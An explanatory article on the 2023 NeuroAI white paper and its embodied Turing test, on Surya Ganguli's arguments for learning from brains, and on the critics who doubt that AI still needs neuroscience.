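# Surya Ganguli and the NeuroAI white paper: should neuroscience guide AI?

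## The white paper and its embodied Turing test

NeuroAI combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers in the field use AI models to explain brains, while others study brains for ideas that would improve AI. In March 2023, 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers made the case for the second kind of work in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). They called for heavy investment in NeuroAI and set the field the goal of passing an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, led the group. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University's Department of Applied Physics, who studies both brains and artificial networks.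 They had labelled an earlier version, posted online in October 2022, a white paper, and the name fits both versions.

Most present-day AI runs on artificial neural networks, which are made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts those weights, example after example, until the outputs are right. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an early version of such networks in 1943, while trying to work out how nerve cells might compute. A convolutional network, a later variety for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. Zador and colleagues trace both convolutional networks and reinforcement learning to the study of animals and their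 brains, but other researchers dispute that history.

Much of AI's recent progress has come from scaling, or using larger networks, more data and more computing power without changing the basic method. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are its best-known product. Zador and colleagues reported that a growing number of AI researchers doubted whether scaling alone would give machines a mouse's ability to get around in a world that keeps changing, and they based their proposal on that doubt.

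### Versions and authors

The paper grew out of discussions after Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's conference *From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys)*. Zador organised the conference with Raia Hadsell of the AI company DeepMind and Blake Richards of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They had planned to hold it at the laboratory on 24–28 March 2020, but the pandemic delayed it to 9–12 November and moved it online. The notice for the online meeting, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *NAISys*, lists 21 keynote and invited speakers, 18 of whom later signed the paper. Ganguli is among the 21, but the laboratory marked the list "pending reconfirmation", so it does not establish that he spoke.

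*Nature Communications* received the manuscript on 11 September 2022. Zador, Richards and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 15 October under a different title, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence: Catalyzing the NeuroAI Revolution*. They revised the preprint on 21 October and again on 22 February 2023. Its online record now shows the old title with the new abstract, which makes the changes easy to miss. The journal accepted the paper on 3 March and published it on 22 March as a Perspective, its category for argued opinion. The paper contains no new experiments.

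The October abstract was two sentences long and called neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI. In March, the phrase became "an essential driver", and three added sentences presented the embodied Turing test as a core component of the programme and a roadmap for the next generation of AI. The body of the October preprint already had a section on the test.

A change further down matters more. The October version said that if AI could match the perception and movement of laboratory animals, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". The published version keeps that claim and adds that matching animals could be "the bulk of the work" in developing general AI. It also says that once a system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, including humans, "may be straightforward". It supports this last idea by noting that animals evolve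 new physical skills quickly, but that is suggestive at best, because evolution started from a working animal each time.

Ganguli's documented role in the white paper is small. According to the contributions statement, which the October preprint lacked, Zador conceived the project and wrote the first draft, and Sean Escola, Richards and Bence Ölveczky joined him in editing the drafts extensively. The other 23 authors, including Ganguli, gave "additional guidance and edits at various stages". He put his name to the whole argument, but nothing on record links him to any particular passage. Under competing interests, he declared an engagement with Meta, the technology company, but gave no details. The white paper cites one of his studies, a 2021 paper on simulated creatures that evolve and learn, as one of eight references for a single sentence about taking advantage of what evolution has already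 produced.

### From conversation to behaviour

Alan Turing's original test, described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), was based on a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to find out which is which. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman, which can be settled by counting. In the simpler form now called the Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine.

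By 2022, conversation was becoming a poor measure of AI. Zador and colleagues wrote in their October preprint that no AI system had passed the Turing test. In the published version, in 2023, they wrote that language models had "made substantial progress" towards passing, and in 2025 *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) said that the test "may be considered passed". Zador and colleagues objected that conversation leaves out most of what animals do. They pointed out that AI could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game.

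The embodied Turing test keeps the original Turing test's comparison with a living being, but the judge compares animal behaviour instead of conversation. Researchers build an artificial version of an animal, either as a robot or in a computer simulation, and give it a task that the animal does. It passes if its behaviour is "indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart". An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The test differs for each species because each has its own abilities.

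Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the idea had forerunners. Roboticists had argued since at least the early 1990s that intelligence needs a body, and Zhang and colleagues point to an older "Total Turing Test" that already included perception and physical action. Zador and colleagues thought that, by 2022, large recordings of animal behaviour and brain activity had become available, along with computers fast enough to simulate large numbers of bodies.

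The tests would get harder in the order that evolution suggests. Nearly all animals move towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. More advanced skills include combining smell with sight, finding the way back to a place, weighing a reward against a danger, and handling objects precisely. Even worms have most of these skills in some form, and fish and mammals have more elaborate versions. The proposed tests therefore run through the animals that neuroscientists already study, from worms through flies and fish to rodents and primates, with each stage building on the one before. These species are more practical choices than beavers and squirrels because researchers have spent decades studying their behaviour, bodies and brains in the laboratory. Researchers would use that knowledge to decide what each test should include and to give the control systems starting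 assumptions, so that the systems need not learn everything from scratch.

The white paper is ambiguous about what it takes to pass the test. In the abstract, the challenge is to interact with the world "at skill levels akin to" those of living animals. In the body of the paper, a machine passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the animal's. A robot squirrel that crossed the canopy faster and more safely than any real squirrel would meet the first standard and fail the second. The first is surely the one that matters to an engineer who wants useful robots, while the second suits a neuroscientist who wants a model of the animal.

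### How a simulated rat would sit the test

The published version describes three ingredients for scoring. The first is recordings of real animals that cover a large part of the species' ethogram, the catalogue of everything it does. Software can now produce these in three dimensions by tracking points on the body in video from several cameras. The second is a body model with a realistic skeleton, muscles, tendons and paws, and the third is a physics simulator, which calculates how the body moves when forces act on it. A control system drives the simulated body, and researchers compare its movements with the recordings. Recordings of brain activity help guide the design of the control system but do not enter the score.

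The white paper cites a simulated rat body, which makes the rat an obvious example. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, built one from measurements of laboratory rats. It has 38 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), touch sensors in the paws, and a camera on the head. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to steer this body through four tasks: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting objects in a maze, escaping from a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network learned all four, so the virtual rat performed respectably on these tasks. It failed as a likeness of a real rat, because its movements did not exactly match those of real rats, although the rhythm of its gallop did.

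Even if likeness is the standard, someone has to choose which behaviours to test. Zador and colleagues leave this to researchers, who may tailor each species' test to their own interests, such as motor control, memory, continual learning or social life. They also call for standardised challenges so that groups can compare their progress. Doing both requires a common list of behaviours, which the paper doesn't provide for the rat or any other animal. The simulated rat in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) shows why the choice matters. It learned from one hour of recordings of a real rat in an open arena, in which the animal did little except walk, rear up, sit still and groom. The simulated rat also has no sight or hearing, and a test confined to gait would not reveal this or its narrow range of behaviour.

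The white paper also does not settle whether a person, a panel of rat experts or a statistical procedure should judge the test. Turing's test had a human interrogator, and Zhang and colleagues, who propose a nonverbal test for robots, have a person interact with the machine for one minute and then decide whether a human is controlling it remotely. People may be easy to fool about rats, or may spot a fake from its fur before it moves. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, gave the newest version of the simulated rat realistic coats in three patterns to make comparison by eye easier. A statistical procedure would not be affected by the coat, but it would assess only what its designers chose to measure.

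Then there is the margin. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* contains a workable measure of likeness, based on 18 features of gait. For each feature the calculation is

|average for real rats − average for the simulated rat| ÷ standard deviation for real rats,

where the standard deviation expresses how widely the real measurements scatter. A score of 0 is a perfect match of averages, and a score of 1 puts the simulated rat one typical scatter away. Across the 18 features the simulated rat averaged 0.59 when walking, 1.19 when trotting and 1.91 when galloping. Is that indistinguishable? With a limit of one standard deviation the walk passes and the other two gaits fail; with a limit of two, all three pass. Nothing in the white paper favours one limit over the other. And the averages are kind to the model, since on the features that describe coordination between the limbs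 even the walk scored 1.49.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, offer a less arbitrary margin. They would measure how much real animals differ from one another, pair by pair, and how much the model differs from each animal. The model passes if it does not differ from the animals systematically more than they differ from one another. For a simulated rat, this is close to what "indistinguishable" ought to mean. In small samples, a poor model can pass because there are too few animals to show that it is different. Feather and colleagues also think that behaviour alone is too weak a test for a model of the brain, since quite different internal processes can produce the same movements, and they would apply the same margin to recordings of brain activity.

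These gaps don't invalidate a proposal of this kind. Zador and colleagues describe the spirit of Turing's test as "a simple qualitative standard", and they expected funders, large research organisations and competitions to supply the common rules. Until somebody does, "passing the embodied Turing test" has no fixed meaning, so two laboratories could disagree about whether the same artificial rat had passed.

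### The three requests

In the rest of the white paper, Zador and colleagues ask for resources, starting with a generation of researchers who are equally comfortable in neuroscience and engineering. They think the hard part is deciding which details of the brain's wiring, physics and chemistry matter for AI and which an engineer can ignore, and they doubt that specialists from one side can do that well. Training in neuroscience has mostly served medicine and the understanding of the brain for its own sake. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had already made a small start in April 2022, when it used its second NAISys meeting to launch a programme that places AI scientists in its neuroscience groups for two years.

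They also want a shared computing platform on which many groups could develop and test artificial animals. They noted that training one network on a single task with a simulated body could take days on specialised hardware, and their plan involves many artificial animals over many generations. They compare the platform to a particle accelerator or a large telescope, which no single university group would build alone. The software has since proved possible on a smaller scale. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) brings body models of the worm, the fly, the rat and other animals into one open system.

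The last request is for basic theoretical and experimental research on neural computation. Neuroscientists know a good deal about individual types of nerve cell and simple circuits, but much less about how some hundred billion cells, of perhaps a thousand types, work together as one intelligent system. Zador and colleagues want to "reverse engineer the brain" and extract principles that would apply to machines. This is the most open-ended of the three requests and the furthest from a pass-or-fail test of a simulated rat.

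The white paper calls mainly for government funding. It argues that American support for AI research was scattered across agencies with other missions, and that even the programmes linking AI with neuroscience paid separate groups to pursue separate questions. It suggests a central directive, through existing bodies or a new agency. The October preprint made this case to the US government, citing bipartisan agreement in Washington and promising American leadership. The published version refers instead to "broad political agreement" and benefit to humanity. Neither version gives a cost. Many of the signatories run laboratories in the field that would receive the money, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to examine their case for learning from brains as closely as any other bid for funds.

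## The case for learning from brains, and Ganguli's version of it

Zador and colleagues make two arguments for NeuroAI. The first is that AI took useful ideas from neuroscience in earlier decades. The second, which could hold even if AI had borrowed little, is that animals do things machines can't, and the explanation lies in their brains. Ganguli has made his own forward-looking case since 2018, and it overlaps with the white paper's less than one might expect given that he signed it.

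### The argument from animals

Written out in steps, the white paper's argument runs like this:

1. Animals move purposefully through a changing world, cope with new situations and use very little energy. The AI systems of 2023 did none of this well.
2. Evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years searching for nerve circuits that make it possible, and researchers who study those circuits can save themselves much of the search.
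3. Abstract thought is recent, and it depends on older skills of perception and movement.
4. So matching animals in perception and movement is most of the work towards human-level AI.
5. Neuroscientists have rich and growing data on mice, rats and monkeys, so neuroscience can guide that work.

Zador and colleagues support the first step with examples. A program could learn to beat people at the video game *Breakout* from only the pixels and the score, yet a small change to the rules, or to a few pixels, could ruin its play. A self-driving car that had never encountered a crate falling off a truck would not recognize the danger, and it might treat an empty plastic bag as something it must avoid no matter what. The researchers argue that animals do better because they are born with most of the skills they need or learn them quickly. They also name design principles that engineers could borrow.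 In "partial autonomy", low-level circuits keep working without instructions from higher-level ones, and in "amortized control", a movement that first needs slow planning becomes a fast reflex.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Evolution may well have found good circuits, but reading them out of a brain could take more effort than developing new ones by training a network. Animal circuits also have to grow from an embryo and repair themselves, so part of what evolution found solves problems engineers don't face.

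The argument depends mostly, though, on the move from the third step to the fourth. Without it, an artificial mouse would be a good model of a mouse and perhaps the start of a useful robot, but there would be no reason to think it was most of the way to a machine that can do what people do. To support this move, the white paper relies on a quotation from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

### Moravec's older skills

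In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for perhaps a billion years, but abstract thought for less than 100,000.

Zador and colleagues join two of Moravec's sentences in reverse order and leave out what he wrote next. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, quotes the whole passage. After calling abstract thought a new trick, Moravec added that it was "not all that intrinsically difficult" and that people find it hard only because they are new to it.

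That line fits the white paper's claim that the last step to human-level AI is small. It also fits the view that machines could take that step without first matching a mouse's abilities. Human reasoning relies on older skills, but we can't tell from the age of each skill whether machine reasoning must do the same.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a version of the evolutionary explanation and draws the second conclusion. He thinks a skill will be hard to reproduce if it is old and if being better at it strongly helped animals to survive and breed. Basic communication meets only the first condition. An animal gains little from communicating well when its neighbours communicate badly, so evolution never improved the skill much. On this view, AI should be able to do software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before it can do the work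 of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Erdil's argument supports studying animals in order to build robots, but it counts against the idea that studying them is the way to reach human-level reasoning.

AI as Normal Technology goes further and denies that the paradox is an established fact. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers notice tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. With those tasks left out, what is easy for people will inevitably seem hard for machines, and vice versa. Yet the same essay speculates that abstract reasoning may not be separable from what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. This is the part of Moravec's thinking that the white paper relies on most, so its crucial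 premise has some support from a sceptic but remains a conjecture.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec compared the robots of his day to simple invertebrates and expected machines with a reptile's senses and movement to follow. His progression of animals resembles the white paper's, but he expected growing computer power, rather than neuroscience, to close the gap.

### What Ganguli wanted AI to borrow

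Ganguli is more specific about what AI should take from brains. His 2018 essay for Stanford's new institute for human-centred AI, *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, lists what AI had already borrowed and then discusses features of the brain it had yet to use.

One of them concerns how the brain assigns blame for mistakes. When a tennis player mishits a ball, which of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, should change? Artificial networks mostly use backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's share of it. But a synapse can respond only to what physically reaches it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins, the strength of nearby synapses, and chemical signals that reflect rewards and errors. Neuroscientists did not know what rule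 synapses follow. Ganguli thought that if they found it, engineers could build chips whose connections all learn in parallel, without the communication that backpropagation requires.

Ganguli also suggested that AI could learn from the complexity of synapses. An artificial network represents each synapse by a single number, while a real synapse in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contains hundreds of kinds of interacting molecules. He argued that this complexity matters, citing mathematical models in which a synapse's strength can vary only within limits, as a real one's must. In those models, a network cannot store a reasonable number of memories unless its synapses have internal dynamics of their own. He also pointed to work from 2017, some of it his own, that used more complex artificial synapses to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task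 overwrites the weights it needed for the first. This is the best supported of his suggestions, but the argument about memory applies less strongly to artificial networks than to brains, because a computer can store its weights very precisely.

Ganguli also drew on the brain's overall organisation. The basal ganglia help to choose actions and learn from reward, and the cerebellum makes practised movements automatic. Nested loops control movement: the spinal cord corrects errors in about 20 milliseconds, the motor cortex makes more sophisticated corrections in about 50, and conscious corrections based on sight take longer still. Mammals have kept this division of labour through 100 million years of separate evolution. In the Stanford essay, Ganguli concluded that training uniform networks from a blank slate of random weights was "likely an infeasible path" to human-like intelligence.

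Evolution may keep a brain design because it works well or because changing it would break too much else, and neither reason shows that other designs must fail.

Ganguli was not asking engineers to copy everything about the brain. He noted that birds and planes produce thrust differently, but a gliding bird and a plane get lift in the same way, because the same laws of aerodynamics apply to both. He hoped for similar laws of intelligence, which would show what any intelligent system must share with a brain and where engineers are free to differ.

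### Gaps in data, energy and robustness

Ganguli (2026) quantified the brain's advantages in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He wrote that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person is exposed to about one hundred million, about 100,000 times fewer. A person would need about 240,000 years to read the model's training text.

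People also learn by looking and moving, so a count of words leaves out most of their experience. Ganguli accepts this but doubts that watching more scenes and objects explains how physics advanced from Newton to Einstein in ten generations. The doubt is fair, but those generations had libraries and universities, and their achievement is weak evidence of what one child can do with one hundred million words.

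A harder objection to answer is that every child starts with the results of 500 million years of vertebrate brain evolution. In *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, a talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco, Ganguli (2024) answered it by counting the information in human DNA. He put this at about 700 megabytes, which he equated with 600 million words. Adding the 100 million words of a person's own experience gives 700 million, compared with the one trillion he then gave for a language model. This reduces the gap from 10,000-fold to about 1,400-fold. With his later figure of ten trillion words, it would be about 14,000-fold.

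This answer measures what evolution kept but not how many lives it took to find it, which would matter to an engineer who had to repeat the search. But the genome's small size does indicate what there is to copy. Erdil points out that the genome is far too small to specify 100 trillion connections, so it can set only the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts. In *Neuroscience and AI*, a Stanford podcast, Weiler raised the evolution objection with Ganguli, who described the adult brain as the product of a little nature and a lot of nurture. The white paper puts more emphasis on what animals can do at birth.

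Many of Ganguli's remedies come from teaching and child development. Babies choose their own training data. In one experiment he describes in the Stanford essay, a baby saw one object apparently pass through a wall and another apparently float. When given both to play with, the baby pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. Older children get lessons in a planned order. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next word in text from the internet, and Ganguli finds it remarkable that they learn anything that way. In 2018 he thought training uniform networks was likely to fail. In 2026 he instead called it "data inefficient", but he still wanted brain-like modules, each with its own learning rules.

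On energy, Ganguli compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts that training a language model can draw, a gap of about six orders of magnitude. Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy, and a brain learns for far longer than a training run lasts. Over 20 years, a brain uses

20 watts × 8,766 hours a year × 20 years ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Zador and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, about 300 times the brain's total. Ganguli's comparison is correct for power, but total energy is the better measure of what learning requires.

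The gap is much wider for Grok 4, a more recent model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training it took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 88,000 times the brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours. Epoch started with 246 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts per chip, then adjusted for other equipment, cooling and the fact that chips rarely run at full power. It based the chip hours largely on vague public statements from xAI, so the total is uncertain, but it would have to be about 300 times too high for the ratio to match GPT-3's.

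This energy gap exists partly because the machines do more computation and partly because each step uses more energy. Erdil estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by the age of 30. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶. On these rough figures, the machine does 10 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic, and hardware accounts for a good deal of the energy gap.

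Once training is over, the gap of six orders of magnitude disappears for ordinary questions. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 108 seconds, and few people could write a good answer faster. AI agents use substantially more energy on longer jobs.

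Ganguli blames digital computing itself for the energy used in training. A digital chip flips bits quickly and reliably at every step, and by the laws of thermodynamics, that speed and reliability require energy. Brains tolerate slow, unreliable steps as long as the final result is good enough. Zador and colleagues note that some synapses pass on only one message in ten. Brains also use extra energy for speed only where they need it. According to the Stanford essay, moving a signal across the tiny gap between two cells takes 2.3 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while sending it a centimetre along a nerve fibre at 100 metres per second takes 6,000. When Weiler asked whether brains could help make AI more efficient, Ganguli thought they could but said "the news is not good", because the problem is the choice of digital hardware. Following the brain's example would mean rethinking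 everything from the electronics to the algorithms.

The robustness gap has no comparable number. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel it badly, and classifiers also confidently label images that look like noise to people as cats or dogs. Ganguli expects more robust systems to emerge from more efficient ones, though this is more a hope than an argument. He told Weiler about a more direct use of neuroscience, in which researchers would train a network to solve a problem while also mimicking recordings from the brain of an animal solving it, then see whether the brain's robustness carries over. He had no results to report at that point.

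### Evolving bodies in simulation

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), the Ganguli study that the white paper cites, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues evolved simulated creatures. Each had a ball for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. Each run began with 576 random bodies. A neural network learned to control each body by reinforcement learning over 5 million interactions with its surroundings, and its average reward at the end was the body's fitness. The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random, copied the fittest with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs or a stiffer joint, and trained the offspring. Each new creature replaced the oldest one in the population. A typical run covered about 4,000 bodies and ten generations in under 16 hours.

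The creatures evolved on flat ground, on rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, or on rough ground where they also had to push a box to a target. Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight unfamiliar tasks, including climbing a slope, escaping from a hilly area and handling a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. With only a fifth of the training, bodies from both rough environments beat the flat-ground ones on every task.

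Later generations also learned faster. The average time to reach a set standard halved within ten generations, although selection rewarded only final performance. In one lineage, the eighth-generation body reached the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin's idea that what ancestors had to learn can gradually become innate through evolution. They suggest, from correlational evidence, that the evolved bodies were easier to control because they were steadier and wasted less energy.

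A related experiment, *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, measured how much each robot improved through learning, then repeated the run as a control, giving each offspring a random body instead of an inherited one. The gain from learning grew over the generations in both versions, but it grew faster when the bodies could evolve. Good bodies therefore seem to help, but they don't explain all of the increase.

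This is real evidence that the shape of a body can make a skill easier to learn, but we learn almost nothing about neuroscience from it. Gupta and colleagues used no recordings from animals and copied no circuit. Offspring inherited only a body, and each controller was a standard network that started from random weights, the blank slate that Ganguli had doubted three years earlier. The study also ran a new search on 1,152 processors, although the white paper cites it for making use of the search that evolution had already done.

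### Physics, and designs that evolution never found

Embodiment has only a small place in Ganguli's own programme. He does not mention the embodied Turing test in his 2026 essay, and he cites the evolution study only in a note, where he remarks that people have embodied experience as well as words. He wants a science of intelligence that unites physics, neuroscience and AI, and he begins with physics.

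One of his examples is the puzzle of why training works. Training lowers a network's error step by step, like a ball rolling downhill, so it seems it should get stuck in the first high valley it reaches. But a point is the bottom of a valley only if the ground rises in every direction. If each direction had an independent even chance of rising, the odds of that would be 1 in 4 with two directions and about 1 in 10³⁰ with a hundred, and a large network has billions. Real directions aren't independent, but when the error is high, there is still nearly always a direction that lowers it. Physicists worked out the shape of such landscapes while studying matter with huge numbers of interacting particles. Diffusion models, which generate images and which Ganguli's laboratory helped invent, also came from physics, in this case thermodynamics.

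Even his own work on data efficiency draws more on physics than on neuroscience. A network's error usually falls as a small power of the amount of data, so each small improvement can take ten times as many examples. Ganguli and his colleagues used statistical physics to show that much of a large random dataset is redundant. With carefully chosen examples, the error can in theory fall exponentially, halving each time a fixed amount of data is added. He told Weiler that they had confirmed this in some practical cases.

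Ganguli also sees no reason to stop at what evolution achieved. He describes hardware in which atoms replace nerve cells and particles of light replace synapses. One such system stores memories like a Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, but more robustly. The idea comes from the study of brains, though no animal could have evolved the device. An engineer who followed this advice would take principles from the brain and try to outdo it. That engineer would have little use for a test that requires a machine to be indistinguishable from an animal.

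## The case that AI does not need neuroscience

In October 2022 the preprint set off an argument on Twitter. LeCun, who had signed it, took part, as did the psychologist Gary Marcus and two DeepMind researchers, David Pfau and Andrew Lampinen. *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge that sides with the preprint, traces the argument to disagreement over how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future. LeCun and Marcus thought that influential early work in AI had come out of brain research, and Marcus listed other ideas from neuroscience that AI researchers had never adopted. Lampinen argued that engineers can find good solutions that look nothing like nature's.

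Whether neuroscience helped AI in the past is a separate question from whether AI still needs it, though it is easy to use evidence about one to answer the other. AI could owe its beginnings to neuroscience and have nothing more to gain from it, or it could have borrowed very little and still be missing something that studying brains would reveal. Serious critics rarely deny that neuroscience helped AI, but they claim that it helped less than its advocates say and that AI can now do without it.

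### What convolutional networks took from the cat

In the October version, Zador and colleagues described convolutional networks as "directly inspired" by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Ganguli is more specific in the Stanford essay, crediting the visual system with the stacking of many layers, convolution, and pooling, in which a unit passes on the strongest response among its neighbours and so ignores small shifts in position. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, writing that convolutional networks and other major advances each began as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding".

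In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman checked this history against the recordings. Convolutional networks apply identical filters everywhere, but the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper differed from one another. Each cell responded to light in one region of the visual field. Some regions had a long, narrow centre with wide flanks, others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks, and some had only two parts, one that excited the cell and one that inhibited it. The regions ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that these regions grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed the forerunner of today's convolutional networks in 1980, did not cite the 1974 study.

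Only some of this counts against convolution. A network can have many different filters, so a variety of shapes is compatible with convolution as long as each shape appears across the whole view. The 1974 result is harder to reconcile with convolution, because it means that cells at the edge of the view are not copies of those in the middle.

The assumption was wrong about the visual cortex and very useful to engineers. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high has 25 weights, and it fits into a 32-by-32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. With one unit for each position, the number of weights depends on how the units connect to the image:

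| Connections | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Each unit sees all 1,024 pixels | 784 × 1,024 = 802,816 |
| Each unit sees one 5-by-5 patch through its own filter | 784 × 25 = 19,600 |
| Each unit sees one patch, and all units share a filter | 25 |

Restricting each unit to a patch has a basis in biology. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, and Fukushima linked his local filters to that orderly map, as xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) explains. The restriction cuts the number of weights by a factor of 41. Sharing one filter across all patches, which contradicts the biology, cuts it by a further factor of 784, and every image then gives that filter 784 patches to learn from. Ganguli credits the retinal map with leading to convolution, but the map explains only why the filters are local, not why they are identical.

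Gershman does not discuss depth or pooling, so his criticism does not apply to those parts of Ganguli's list. Zador has more or less conceded the point about convolution. He told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that the useful idea was to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The idea came from studying the cat's cells, but he said it "maybe could have come from some other angle".

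### Temporal-difference learning

The white paper's other main example is reinforcement learning, and Gershman concentrates on its best-known algorithm, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ. A chess program that learns this way can lower its opinion of a position as soon as the next move makes things look worse, without waiting to lose the game.

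In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published their first major paper on classical conditioning, the kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell. They returned to the subject in a 1990 book chapter that drew on largely the same experiments. Only the chapter used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had set out in 1988. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the pair should have found the algorithm in 1981. Their understanding of the problem a learner has to solve had changed in between.

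This is a good argument against the idea that the experiments contained the answer, but a weaker one against the idea that they raised the question. Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn as well as build machines that learn, and we can't know whether they would have kept working on the problem for a decade without their interest in animals.

Zador and colleagues also credited recordings of neural activity during learning, but the only such study cited in the October version, on dopamine and the prediction of reward, appeared in 1997, nine years after Sutton's algorithm. The published version adds two older works on brains and reinforcement, from 1968 and 1972. Gershman thinks the exciting biology came after the algorithm, when neuroscientists used it to interpret their recordings.

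Zador's example, the neural network itself, is better than either of these. In *NeuroAI*, a history of the field published in The Transmitter in November 2024, he describes how Donald Hebb drew attention in 1949 to the synapse as the place where learning happens, and how Frank Rosenblatt built a network in 1958 that learned by changing its connections. Gershman sets this example aside because he wants to test specific contributions rather than general ideas about neural computation, but it is enough to refute the claim that neuroscience never helped AI.

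It also shows how little neuroscience AI needed to get started. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's original framework "complete rubbish". If he is right, AI got its foundation from a poor model of the brain, which counts against the view that it now needs a more accurate one.

### Knowing which details to copy

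Gershman also doubts that researchers can discover principles of computation just by observing the brain. They find structure in neural recordings only when they know what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge has usually come from outside biology. Neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory and their models of memory from statistical mechanics.

Gershman thinks the word "inspiration" becomes almost meaningless if advocates defend it as always loose, though he agrees that nobody wants to copy everything. To choose which details to carry over, engineers need a theory of computation, and the data do not provide one.

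The advocates' lists support his view. Ganguli traces pooling to Hubel and Wiesel's distinction between two types of cell. Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, traces it to lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress their neighbours. He makes this claim in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay The Transmitter had published online by late January 2025. When two well-informed neuroscientists trace the same technique to different findings, the link between findings and techniques is probably too loose to guide the next invention.

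Zador and colleagues want people trained in both neuroscience and AI to choose which details of the brain to copy, but those people would still need a theory to guide the choice. Zador studied ion channels, the pores that let a nerve cell fire, for part of his graduate work, and told Middlebrooks that he sees no reason to put them in a machine. He thinks the chemicals that adjust whole circuits are obviously important to animals, but he doesn't know how to turn them into a principle an engineer could use.

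By 2026 Zador and colleagues were more hopeful. They write that new tools, including a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, let researchers extract specific algorithms from biology for the first time. Buonomano's essay makes a discouraging comparison with ChatGPT. Engineers know every connection and weight in it, but this has not given them any immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

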